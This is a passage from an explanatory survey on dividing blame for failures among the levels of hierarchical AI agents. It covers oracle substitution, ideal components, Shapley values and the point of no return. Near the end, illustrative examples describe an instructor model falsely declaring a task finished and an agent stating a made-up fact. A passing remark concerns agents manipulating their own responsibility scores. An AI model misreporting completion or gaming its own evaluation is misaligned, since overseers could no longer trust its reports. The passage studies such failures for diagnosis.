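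All three effects make the executor look better than it would with an ordinary instructor. For DescribeWorld, 2.8 points is therefore closer to a minimum for the failures the executor contributed to, and some of the 15.1 points attributed to the instructor may have begun as executor errors.

In robots that use cameras, an oracle also removes perception errors. DescribeWorld presents its map as symbols, so it leaves little room for such errors. *PRISM* (2026) measured their effect on 45 simulated household tasks with GPT-5.2 as the planner. The success rate was 74.0 percent with a perfect list of visible objects and 62.0 percent when a VLM identified the objects from images. Randomly deleting 40 percent of the objects from the perfect list reduced success less, to 64.0 percent, because the VLM's mistakes were systematic. A gold instruction would hide these perception errors, and a developer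 might then try to improve the planner's reasoning when the problem was perception.

The remedy is to supply one kind of help at a time. *SCOPER* (2026) does this for models that direct a simulated robot. In one condition, the model receives a correct description of what is in view. In another, it receives feedback on whether its last action had the intended effect, but no hint about what to do next. *SCOPER* also uses the logs to count failed episodes in which the agent met the goal at some point but kept going, which gives an upper limit on what perfect stopping could add. In DescribeWorld, the oracle could likewise decide only when a new instruction is due and leave the wording to the instructor, which would show how many of the 15.1 points come from timing.

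### Gold plans and human instructors in recent agents

The agent in DescribeWorld consists of small networks that Weir and colleagues trained from scratch in 2022 on template-generated text. Its error shares are useful as a worked example, but they are weak evidence of where today's agents fail. Researchers have since run similar tests on robots and computer-use agents that use much larger models.

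A person can stand in for the oracle when no program can supply the right instruction. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA for a real robot arm to accept several styles of command, ranging from whole tasks ("put the carrot in the pot") through subtasks and single motions to points in the camera image. A person then gave the commands and could interrupt with a new one, but had to wait at least two seconds between commands to avoid steering the arm continuously. When the person could use every style, the robot succeeded at nearly 100 percent of the tasks.

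By the subtraction rule, the executor's share would be close to zero. But the person did worse when restricted to any single style of command, and worst with ordinary task-level commands. Pointing worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the VLA could grasp things it could not identify by name. The person was therefore working around a weakness in the executor. The test shows that this executor can do the tasks under a skilled instructor who watches it closely, but not that its failures under a VLM are the VLM's fault.

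Human instructors also make mistakes. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that people averaged 90.5 percent on 16 robot memory tasks run with an oracle planner. GPT-6 Astra averaged 77.8 percent but beat them on several tasks, including one where it succeeded every time and they succeeded 80 percent of the time. Task-specific corrections raised its average to 94.6 percent. If a model can outperform the people who supply the gold reference, the completion rate with human instructions is not an upper limit, and some shares will be negative.

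*Plover* (2026) gave a computer-use agent a human instructor. The instructor, an expert and the paper's first author, guided the agent through 26 tasks that it had failed or only partly completed. The expert could give advice in words, mark up the screen and edit the plan. With this guidance, 17 tasks succeeded fully, six succeeded partly and three still failed. But the researchers re-ran only the unsuccessful tasks. Some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt without help, and the design could not detect tasks where guidance would have made the agent fail. Re-running the successful tasks with guidance and the unsuccessful ones without it would have addressed both problems.

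*PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in a simulated smart home on tasks such as loading a dishwasher and starting it. The researchers trained two VLAs on human demonstrations and ran each one alone, with a VLM planner, and with a planner that could also operate appliances through software. None of these six combinations completed any of the 120 test episodes, so the researchers also measured progress, the percentage of the plan that a robot completed before its first failed subtask. Progress ranged from 5.9 to 10.8 percent.

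Pyo and colleagues then replaced one part at a time with an ideal one. With correct plans and software access to the appliances, more than 90 percent of the failed runs still stopped at moving to a place, picking something up or operating a door. If correct plans cannot raise the completion rate above zero, the subtraction rule assigns zero points to the planner and all 100 to the executor. But when an oracle carried out every physical action perfectly, the best planner completed only 57.3 percent of its plan.

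So both levels were inadequate, and testing with correct plans alone would have revealed only the executor's failures. The planner's mistakes made no difference in the ordinary runs because the robots rarely got far enough for them to matter, but they would matter with a better executor. For an agent that fails nearly all the time, it is therefore worth testing the existing planner with a perfect executor as well as the existing executor with perfect plans, and measuring partial progress in both tests.

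## Replacing or improving one component

An *ideal component* does its own job perfectly on the input the agent actually gives it, whereas a gold output is correct for the task even if the levels above made a mistake. Suppose the describer in the house example writes "build house on road" instead of "build house on field". An ideal instructor would then give perfect instructions for building on a road, and the agent would fail. Gold instructions would lead the agent to the field, because DescribeWorld's oracle works from the true task and doesn't use the description.

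Replacing a component's outputs with gold outputs helps establish what went wrong in failed episodes. Swapping in an ideal component, or a better one, shows how much an upgrade would help with the rest of the agent unchanged.

### What a perfect instructor would gain

Gold instructions raise the completion rate in DescribeWorld from 68.4 to 97.2 percent, but they undo the describer's mistakes as well as the instructor's. Weir and colleagues never tested a perfect instructor that had to use the describer's own texts. Their figures do allow a rough estimate. Such an instructor would help mainly when the describer had the goal right, and in those episodes it would raise the completion rate from the level with gold descriptions to the level with gold instructions. If $w_c$ is the share of tasks in category $c$ and $d_c$ is the share of descriptions there with the right goal, then

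$$\text{gain} \approx \sum_c w_c\, d_c\, \big(R_{\text{gold instr},c} - R_{\text{gold descr},c}\big) \approx 12 \text{ points}.$$

With a perfect instructor, the agent would complete about 80 percent of its tasks, assuming that the describer's correct descriptions are not concentrated on the easier tasks in each category and that wrong descriptions lead to accidental successes as often as before. The difference from gold instructions is largest where the describer is weak. In clearing items, gold instructions gain 27.8 points over gold descriptions, but the describer gets the goal right only 37.5 percent of the time, so a perfect instructor would gain about 10 points.

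Replacing the describer's output with a gold description is almost the same as replacing the describer with an ideal one, because no level above it can pass it a wrong input. The two differ when the demonstration doesn't settle what the task is. For example, a demonstration of a house on a field might also fit the task "build house", so even an ideal describer might give the wrong description.

People can stand in for an ideal component if they are given only the information that the component receives. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used this method on an image-captioning system. In that system, a detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model turns the words into candidate captions, and a reranker picks one. Online workers corrected the output of each component in turn. Workers correcting the language model's output were not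 shown the image, because the language model does not receive it. Workers replacing the reranker could choose only from its top ten captions.

Before any corrections, 57.8 percent of the captions were satisfactory. Corrections to the detector raised this to 68.0 percent, corrections to the language model raised it to 59.3 percent, and corrections to the reranker raised it to 73.6 percent. A gold output from the reranker would have been a good caption for every image, so using one would not have measured how much a better reranker could achieve.

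The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. Improvements to the reranker directly improve the final caption, whereas a corrected word list still has to pass through the language model, which sometimes spoils it. In one case, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers corrected the list, the language model assigned a low probability to a bear with glasses and produced a worse caption, about a person.

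### One weak skill inside a level

The component that needs replacing can be smaller than a level. In *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021) trained an instructor and an executor for household tasks in the ALFRED simulator, such as heating an apple. Their method needed written instructions for only 10 percent of the demonstrations and inferred the rest. It did about as well on individual subtasks as a version with instructions for every demonstration, which completed 53 percent of them, but it completed 0.0 percent of whole tasks.

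The breakdown by skill explains most of this. The 53 percent averages eight kinds of subtask equally, with success rates from 82 percent for cooling an object to 15 percent for going to a place. Navigation makes up only an eighth of that average but about 80 percent of the actions in the demonstrations, and a task may need several trips. If a task needs three trips and each succeeds independently 15 percent of the time, the agent will complete the task in about 0.3 percent of episodes, even if it does everything else perfectly. The training data probably made navigation worse, because the agent has to search unfamiliar rooms and the demonstrations contain no searching.

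Sharma and colleagues then passed the subtasks that begin with "Find" to a different program and left the instructor and the other skills alone. The completion rate rose to 16.1 percent with a navigation module from HLSM, another household agent, and to 40.4 percent with a planner that had full knowledge of the scene. An error share for the whole executor would have been correct but not very useful, since it could have led someone to replace the entire executor when it was already good at heating and cooling things.

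Only the 16.1 percent result, from using HLSM's navigation, shows what a realistic upgrade would gain. The 40.4 percent result is closer to one with gold outputs, because the planner is given the apple's location, while even an ideal navigation module would have to look for it. The complete HLSM system scored 17.2 percent in the same study, so using its navigation brought the agent almost level with it.

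### Changing one part of a robot agent at a time

In the Google DeepMind study of robot design choices, Hu and colleagues applied the same method to a simulated two-armed robot, changing one component of a standard set-up at a time. The standard instructor is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a VLM that Google has since superseded, set to reason before it answers (its "thinking" mode). The standard executor is a VLA with about 3 billion parameters, which returns control every eight seconds. The instructor receives the camera image and a text description of the scene, which includes information from the simulator's hidden state about which objects are touching.

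Short tasks involve moving a single object, long tasks need several such steps, and reasoning tasks describe the goal indirectly, like the one about the sourest fruit. The table shows success rates in percent, each over 1,000 trials and with a standard error between 0.8 and 1.7 points.

| Component changed | Version | Short | Long | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard set-up | 75.8 | 52.4 | 72.6 |
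| Instructor | Flash, thinking off | 72.6 | 47.0 | 71.8 |
| Instructor | Flash-Lite (smaller), thinking off | 70.5 | 48.7 | 58.5 |
| Instructor | Flash-Lite, thinking on | 74.4 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| Instructor | Pro (larger), thinking on | 70.1 | 53.1 | 74.4 |
| Executor | 1 billion parameters | 63.4 | 41.3 | 66.9 |
| Executor | 1 billion, fine-tuned in the simulator | 54.6 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| Return of control | Instructor's advance estimate | 72.2 | 43.5 | 72.3 |
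| Return of control | Success detector | 74.7 | 57.4 | 80.9 |
| Scene description | None, image only | 67.6 | 38.8 | 69.2 |
| Scene description | Plain text | 67.9 | 35.7 | 62.8 |
| Scene description | Text based on bounding boxes | 73.9 | 47.9 | 68.5 |
| Memory | Summary of earlier episodes | 79.5 | 60.0 | 80.3 |

The study gives two success rates for the standard set-up on long tasks, 52.4 percent in most tables and 58.2 percent in the table on memory length. The other memory lengths in that table gave between 57.8 and 59.9 percent. If the true rate is nearer 58 percent, the success detector brings no gain on long tasks, and much of the gain from the summary of earlier episodes disappears too.

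Turning on thinking in the instructor helped the smaller model most, raising its success rate on reasoning tasks by 16.7 points. Flash gained only 0.8 points, which could be noise. With thinking on, model size made little difference, and the largest model did worst on short tasks. Hu and colleagues also found no steady gain from size with a different set of models. In a second simulator, Qwen3-VL instructors with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters succeeded in 76.0, 70.7 and 73.3 percent of trials.

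The same instructor did much better when it received better information about the scene, so it must have been issuing some bad commands without it. A larger model can only fix mistakes that come from a lack of size, so the result of switching to one doesn't show that the instructor was making few mistakes.

The 3-billion-parameter VLA executor beat the 1-billion one by 12.4 points on short tasks and 11.1 on long ones. Extra training in the test simulator cut the small VLA's success on long tasks from 41.3 to 7.5 percent. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned another VLA on a single instruction, which cut the whole agent's success rate from 73.3 to 32.0 percent. An executor can improve at its training tasks but work less well with an instructor, because it responds less well to other commands.

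Hu and colleagues also replaced the VLA with a scripted program that almost perfectly carries out any command it can parse and otherwise does nothing. With this program, the full agent succeeded about 95 percent of the time on a set of hard long tasks. Removing parts of the upper level, such as the memory or the scene description, could reduce this to nearly zero. The standard learned VLA completed 25.3 percent of the long tasks from the task instruction alone, without any instructor, so it may have compensated for some of the instructor's poor commands, which the scripted program could not do.

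**Scene description.** This is the closest the study comes to testing a describer. As in DescribeWorld, the instructor depends on text written by something else. But here the text describes the current scene rather than the task, a VLM rewrites it before each command, and the instructor can also see the image. Adding a plain description lowered success on reasoning tasks by 6.4 points compared with the image alone. Success on long tasks fell by 3.1 points, but that drop is less certain.

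Better descriptions raised success on long tasks. When the VLM first drew boxes around the objects and used them to write the text, success was 9.1 points higher than with the image alone. Adding contact information from the simulator brought the gain to 13.5 points. A developer could use the boxes on a real robot, since they come from the same image. The contact information is partly a gold output, because a camera can't always show whether a gripper is touching a cup.

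The table shows developers the gain from each available option, but it cannot rank the components by how much they matter. Changes such as tripling an executor's size and switching on an instructor's thinking mode have no common unit. Hu and colleagues combined the best options and reached 67.1 percent on long tasks, compared with 40.6 percent for a simple hierarchy. On a real robot, a version without any simulator information put 12 of 15 fruits on the right plates, while the simple hierarchy placed 9 correctly.

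### Making a component worse by known amounts

Often no better component is available, but developers can make the existing one worse in measured steps and record the completion rate at each step. If the rate hardly changes, small improvements to that component would probably gain little. If it drops steeply, making the component more accurate is worth the effort.

Hu and colleagues tested the success detector by corrupting its answers with a probability of 10, 30 or 50 percent. In one series of tests the detector reported success too early, and in the other it missed real successes. Errors at 10 percent slightly raised performance. At higher rates, false reports of success did serious damage, probably because the instructor moved on to the next command too soon. Missed successes had a moderate effect.

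Repeated checking explains much of this asymmetry. Suppose the detector checks five times while the robot is still working on a command. With a 50 percent chance of a false report at each check, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97.$$

By contrast, the detector usually corrects a missed success at the next check. The probability of missing five in a row is only 3 percent. But both calculations assume that the errors are independent, as they were in the experiment. Hu and colleagues warn that a real detector may keep making the same mistake while the scene looks the same. The robot could then stay stuck on a finished command for a long time, so the experiment probably understates the harm from missed successes.

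Degrading two components by the same amount also partly makes up for the lack of a common unit for comparing them. *PRISM* deleted objects either from what its household agent could see or from the agent's memory. Deleting 20 percent lowered the success rate from 74.0 to 72.0 percent in both cases, while deleting 40 percent lowered it to 64.0 percent for perception and 68.0 percent for memory. This suggests that the agent depends more on perception, but the four-point gap amounts to about two of the 45 tasks.

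A component can also be improved by degrees. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the workers' corrections, which would show the effect of making a component better but not perfect.

### Upgrades that compensate for another component

The component whose upgrade helped most is not necessarily the one at fault, as the last row of the robot table suggests. Hu and colleagues ran the agent on a task for ten episodes and had a VLM summarize what the executor could and could not do. Giving the instructor this summary raised success on reasoning tasks from 72.6 to 80.3 percent. The executor had not changed, but it may still have been at fault, because the instructor presumably did better by avoiding commands that the VLA carries out badly. A more capable VLA would have made the summary less useful.

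An agent can improve substantially without any change to its executor. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a mobile robot's success rate from 19 to 47 percent with interventions around an unchanged vision-language-action (VLA) model. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, such higher-level interventions help when the system recognizes the failure, can select a remedy, and has a lower-level component capable of carrying it out. The smart-home tests by Pyo and colleagues did not meet the last condition, and the completion rate stayed at zero even with correct plans.

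The best instructor also depends on the executor. *π0.5* (2025), which introduced the VLA of that name, kept the executor fixed and tried several instructors on household jobs. The model did best when it chose its own subtasks, beating even an expert human included as an upper bound. GPT-4, now a very old model, did worst, although it had a description of the task and a list of the most common commands. The executor had trained on the same kind of subtask labels that its own instructor produces, so the two were probably well matched in wording and step size. Someone who tried only GPT-4 might have concluded that the instructor was not worth upgrading.

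In some agents, one component's errors make up for another's weakness. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, tested this with a mechanical puzzle in which some parts can move only when others are in the right position. In a simulated version, GPT-4o chose the moves and received a report on the outcome of each one. The researchers deliberately reversed some of these reports. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23.3 percent of trials. Success peaked at about 66 percent when 40 percent of the reports were false. Each rate comes from only 30 trials, and newer models may behave differently.

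GPT-4o probably did worse with accurate reports because it kept repeating the same sequence of moves. About 80 percent of trials with accurate reports contained such a loop, and loops were least common at the noise level where success peaked. Upgrading a noisy perception system to a perfect one would have made this agent worse, and the subtraction rule would have assigned perception a negative share of the failures, even though the planner's loops were the probable cause. One could test this explanation by blocking any sequence of moves the model has already tried and checking whether accurate reports still lead to fewer solutions than false ones.

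## Dividing the blame when levels interact

The error shares for DescribeWorld came from correcting the levels in one order, from the describer down. When a single episode contains mistakes at two levels, a different order gives different shares.

A hypothetical agent with an instructor and an executor attempts 100 episodes and completes 55. Of the 45 failures, the instructor alone causes 20 and the executor alone causes 10. In the other 15, each level makes a mistake that would have ruined the episode by itself, so the agent succeeds only if both levels are repaired. For example, the instructor orders the wrong building, and the executor would have put even the right one in the wrong place.

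Repairing the instructor first fixes 20 episodes. Repairing the executor afterwards fixes the remaining 25, including 15 that needed both repairs. In the opposite order, repairing the executor fixes 10 episodes and repairing the instructor fixes 35.

| Order of repair | Instructor's share | Executor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor first | 20 | 25 |
| Executor first | 35 | 10 |
| Average of the two | 27.5 | 17.5 |

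Each order accounts for all 45 points of failure, but which level looks like the bigger problem depends on the order, because whichever level comes second gets the credit for all 15 double failures.

### Averaging over every order

The *Shapley value* gets rid of this dependence by averaging a level's gain over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a total among the players of a cooperative game. To apply it to an agent, let $v(S)$ be the completion rate when the levels in the set $S$ are gold and the others are unchanged. In the made-up case, $v$ is 55 with no repairs, 75 with a gold instructor, 65 with a gold executor and 100 with both. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ levels, the share of level $i$ is

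$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the gain from repairing level $i$ when the levels in $S$ are already gold. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those levels come before $i$. With two levels, both fractions are one half, so the instructor gets $(20+35)/2 = 27.5$ points and the executor gets $(10+25)/2 = 17.5$.

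Some variants of the Shapley value favour orders that follow the causal structure, which could justify using the top-down order, because each level works from what the level above has written. But *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026; not the Sharma of the household-task study), a study of simulated payment-handling agents, cites a warning that such variants can give counter-intuitive results outside a narrow class of models.

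### The DescribeWorld shares again

In DescribeWorld, gold instructions give a completion rate of 97.2 percent whatever the description says, because the executor never sees the description and the oracle does not use it. A gold description is therefore worth 13.7 points if it comes first and nothing if the instructions are already gold. Gold instructions are worth 28.8 points if they come first and 15.1 after a gold description. The averages are

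$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{describer} &= (13.7 + 0)/2 = 6.85\\
\text{instructor} &= (28.8 + 15.1)/2 = 21.95
\end{aligned}
$$

The top-down rule makes the describer and the instructor look almost equally harmful. With the average, the instructor's share is about three times as large, although the agent and its completion rates are the same.

The wider gap may be misleading. Gold instructions undo the describer's mistakes as well as the instructor's, so the average credits the instructor with part of the describer's repair. By the rough estimate given earlier, an ideal instructor working from the describer's own text would gain only about 12 points. Replacing 28.8 with 12 lowers the instructor's share to about 13.5 and raises the describer's to about 15, which puts the describer slightly ahead. The result therefore depends on what counts as repairing a level, which averaging over orders does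 not settle. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about teams of language models, where choosing which agents to keep or remove does not fully define what the scores measure.

Both calculations repair the executor last, which leaves its share at 2.8 points. A Shapley value for all three levels would also need the completion rates when an oracle executor follows the agent's own instructions, once with the describer's texts and once with gold descriptions. Weir and colleagues did not run this experiment. If the rates were, for example, 75 and 90 percent, the executor's share would rise to 4.9 points. The experiment would also reveal executor mistakes that the oracle's instructions normally hide by repeating an order until it succeeds.

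The oracle executor would have to carry out each instruction as written, even a wrong one. If it pursued the true task instead, it would complete every episode regardless of the instructions. The same formula would then assign the executor 14.9 of the 31.6 points of failure, more than either of the other levels, even though the real executor completes 97.2 percent of tasks when its instructions are right. An executor that follows instructions literally is feasible, since the scripted one in the Google DeepMind robot study already carried out any command it could parse.

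### When a better component makes the whole worse

Unlike in the made-up case, it is often unclear which level made a mistake in the image-captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied. One caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector had listed "blender", but with a low score of 0.57. The language model wrote an unlikely sentence around the word, and the reranker picked that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues call such components *entangled*, because the quality of each one's output depends on the others, and nobody can separate their contributions by inspecting the final caption.

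This is why online workers repaired each component's output. The full results cover 1,000 images and also include separate repairs to the detector's object list and activity list, and a run with all three components repaired. To repair the language model, workers removed candidate captions that made no sense or read badly. A caption counted as satisfactory if a majority of raters gave it 4 or 5 out of 5.

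| Repair | Satisfactory captions (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1 | 11.3 |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1 | −0.7 |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0 | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6 | 15.8 |
| All three components | 86.9 | 29.1 |

The separate gains for the three components add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from repairing everything. The components may still interact, because interactions can cancel out in the total. An image that needs two repairs adds nothing to the separate gains, while an image that either of two repairs would fix counts twice. Calculating Shapley values would require testing each pair of repairs, and Nushi and colleagues report no such tests. The full set of repairs and ratings cost up to 1,850 dollars, almost half of it for the language model, whose repair produced the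 smallest gain.

Correcting the activities slightly reduced the share of satisfactory captions. The drop was seven images in a thousand and could be chance, but most of the automatic caption scores fell as well. The language model sometimes could not form a sensible sentence from the correct activity words and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office", which could explain the drop. Nushi and colleagues call this *non-monotonic error*, meaning that improving one component can make the whole system worse. It also makes averages harder to interpret, because a component with a near-zero share of the blame may be harmless, or repairing it may fix some captions and spoil about as many others.

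Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, found something similar in language-model agents by testing all 32 combinations of five add-ons: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. In this study, $v(S)$ is the agent's score with only the add-ons in $S$ switched on, so the Shapley value measures the benefit of having a component, not of repairing it. On questions that require combining several facts, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five add-ons, on a scale from 0 to 1. Planning had a Shapley value of −0.029. The planning prompt may have contained no mistake, but on average the other add-ons worked worse with it.

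The shares also changed with the task. Reflection's share was 0.004 on those questions and 0.065 on mathematics problems. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which is also no longer a current model, all the tested combinations scored about the same, so this kind of interference may matter little in stronger agents.

### What counts as a cause

Lawyers and philosophers face the same difficulty when an outcome has several causes. The *but-for test*, which courts often use, counts an act as a cause of an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes how the test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have started the fire. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so neither passes the test. By the same test, the 15 double failures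 in the made-up case have no cause.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl deal with this by allowing changes to other facts first. The lightning is a cause because the fire would have depended on it if the arsonist had not dropped the match. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, derive a number from this idea. An event's *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters have to switch before any single vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six has a degree of 1.

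In the made-up case, the instructor has a degree of 1 in each of the 20 episodes it alone caused to fail and 1/2 in each of the 15 double failures. These add up to 27.5, which equals its Shapley value. The executor's total of 17.5 also equals its Shapley value.

The two measures give different results if the interaction is of the opposite kind, where either repair alone would fix the failure. Suppose the 15 episodes fail only because the instructor gives a vague instruction and the executor handles vague instructions badly. Repairing the instructor gains 35 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is still 27.5. But both levels now have a degree of responsibility of 1 in all 15 episodes, which raises the totals to 35 for the instructor and 25 for the executor. These add up to 60, although there were only 45 failures, so degrees of responsibility do not divide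 up the failure rate. Shapley values divide it up exactly but, unlike degrees of responsibility, do not distinguish failures that need both repairs from failures that either repair would fix.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that the degree of responsibility also has a limitation. It depends only on the size of the smallest set of changes that includes the event, not on how many such sets there are. Suppose fixing a failure requires repairing the executor and at least one of the describer and the instructor. All three levels have a degree of 1/2, although only the executor's repair is indispensable. The Shapley value assigns two thirds of the blame to the executor and one sixth to each of the other levels.

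A harder problem for the but-for test is *preemption*, where one cause acts before another can. In a standard example that Halpern discusses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her throw.

Something like this probably happens in the DescribeWorld tasks that involve covering a terrain, where most episodes with a wrong description would have failed at the instructor anyway. Completion rates cannot separate this case from one where both levels' mistakes did damage, because both need the same repairs. Halpern handles the bottle example by adding variables that record whose rock hit it. For an agent, the log of the individual episode contains the equivalent information.

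An analysis can also attribute a failure only to the variables it includes. In one of Sharma's payment episodes, a message confirming payment was lost, and the agent didn't ship the goods. An attribution method that could change only the agent's decisions attributed the failure to the decision not to ship, although the agent had no evidence of payment. On 365 episodes where Sharma had planted faults in the messages, this method attributed the failure to the agent every time. Similarly, an analysis of a robot that covers only the instructor and the executor would attribute errors made by a camera or a success detector to those two levels.

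Chockler and Halpern account for missing information with a separate measure, the *degree of blame*, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the decision-maker knew, or should have known, beforehand. A doctor who prescribes a drug with an unknown side effect can be fully responsible for a death and yet not to blame. The same can be true of an executor that crosses penalized water because its instruction omitted the warning.

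### Conditions that no division can meet together

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider how to divide blame among agents that take many decisions towards a shared goal. The total blame is the gap between the best expected reward the group could achieve and the reward it actually achieves. A subset's contribution is how much the group would gain if that subset acted optimally while the others kept their present behaviour. This differs from gold substitution because an optimal agent works around its partners' weaknesses. An optimal instructor, for example, would avoid commands that the executor carries out badly. The gains are never negative, since an agent can always keep its old behaviour.

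The paper gives the strongest argument for the Shapley value, a version of a known theorem. It is the only method that meets three conditions:

- the blame adds up to the whole gap;
- agents that contribute equally to the gap get equal blame;
- an agent's blame depends only on what its repair would add to each possible set of other repairs, and does not fall if those additions grow.

Scoring agents one at a time fails the first condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested this with four agents that all made the same wrong choice. When changing one agent's choice would have been enough to close the gap, the scores added up to more than the gap. When two agents had to change together, every agent scored zero.

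Some reasonable conditions for dividing blame are provably incompatible. No method can make the blame add up to the gap, treat equal contributors equally, assign no blame to agents that never affect the result, and also guarantee that an agent's blame does not rise when a change in its behaviour helps the group. The Shapley value lacks the last guarantee.

The made-up agent can illustrate this. Suppose its developers retrain the executor on the instructor's own sloppy wording. The agent now completes 60 episodes instead of 55, but it has become worse at following gold instructions and completes only 63 with them, down from 75. The executor's share becomes

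$$\frac{(65 - 60) + (100 - 63)}{2} = 21,$$

up from 17.5, although the retraining improved the agent. A team whose work was judged by its level's share would have a reason not to make this change. Incentives of this kind are also a concern in a follow-up by Triantafyllou and Singla (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, which argues that a measure of responsibility should take into account an agent's ability to manipulate its own score.

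As a compromise, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose *average participation*, which splits each subset's gain equally among the members that matter and averages over all subsets. It meets a weaker version of the guarantee about helpful changes but leaves some blame unassigned. In the original made-up case, the instructor would get 14.2 of the 45 points and the executor 10.8, leaving 20 unassigned.

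### One number per level, or a list of repairs

A single number per level is easy to compare across agents and over time. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Shapley values to compare models in four roles within an agent: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with an agent that used the same small model for every role, then tested all 16 combinations of that model and another across the four roles. They report that combining models with high Shapley values led to predictable improvements.

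Shapley values have also divided the blame correctly in a test where the right answer was known in advance. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) simulated a three-step run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimated values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for the third.

Interactions may also be weak enough to ignore. For Liu's small model on the multi-fact questions, a formula that added a fixed amount for each add-on explained 92 percent of the variation across the 32 combinations. The order of repair would hardly matter if this were typical of hierarchical agents, but in DescribeWorld it changes the describer's share from 13.7 points to zero. Developers therefore need to check before assuming that effects add up.

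The main argument against a single number is that it does not predict the result of any particular repair. The instructor in the made-up case has a share of 27.5 points, but a developer who perfects only the instructor will gain 20. If either repair alone could fix the 15 shared failures, the gain would be 35, but the instructor's Shapley value would still be 27.5.

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists every smallest set of repairs that turns a failed run into a success. The list is {instructor, executor} if the failure needs both repairs, but has two separate entries, {instructor} and {executor}, if either repair would fix it. Taking the two events with the highest Shapley values reproduced the full list in only a third of 90 simulated failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair because this method always named two events, even when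 one repair was enough. But a ranking doesn't show how many of the events need repair, or whether repairing any one of them would be enough.

Searching for one smallest sufficient repair can also take far fewer reruns, which suits someone who only wants to know what to fix. Sharma needed an average of 2.3 reruns per episode to find one, compared with 280.1 to calculate Shapley values for all the message faults. These repairs removed all the losses caused by the faults, while choosing the best single repair removed 82.4 percent. In 27.8 percent of the episodes with such losses, the gains from separate repairs did not add up to the total.

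Sharma's agents were deterministic programs, so one rerun was enough to show whether a repair worked. But a language-model agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. In a small test with real language models, Li and colleagues ran each repair three times and required at least two successes.

An agent with three levels has only eight combinations of gold and ordinary levels, so testing all of them on the same episodes is practical. Those runs are enough to compute the Shapley values and produce the list of repairs. In the made-up case, the list would show 20 failures that need only the instructor, 10 that need only the executor and 15 that need both. A developer can work out the gain from any repair or pair of repairs from these counts, but not from the shares of 27.5 and 17.5.

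## Finding the responsible level in a single failed episode

Error shares are averages, so a developer can't use them to determine what went wrong in a single episode. By the top-down rule, the instructor accounts for 48 percent of the failures in DescribeWorld, but a developer looking at one house on the wrong terrain still has to find out whether the instructor caused that failure. The developer has to go through the log, list the errors and choose the one that ruined the task. Choosing is often the hard part, because a long episode can contain many errors that did no lasting harm.

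### Which error was decisive?

The *decisive error* is the error after which the agent did not recover the task. Researchers have made this precise in different ways. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return, the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every possible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\,\}.$$

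In their study of a mobile robot, Wang and colleagues look for the earliest error that the agent never corrected. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest error whose correction would have made the episode succeed.

The level to blame can depend on which of these definitions is used. Suppose the task is again to put the sourest fruit in the bowl. The instructor issues "put the lime in the bowl", but the executor picks up the orange and puts that in. The instructor then looks at the new camera image, misses the mistake and declares the task finished, which ends the episode. The executor made the earliest error that the agent never corrected, and picking up the lime would have led to success. But failure became inevitable only when the instructor ended the episode, because until then it could have ordered the executor to swap the fruit.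 The instructor is therefore to blame under the definition in Chen and colleagues.

In a similar example, one agent states a made-up fact and a fact-checking agent misses it two steps later. The blame goes to the checker because the mistake was still recoverable at that point.

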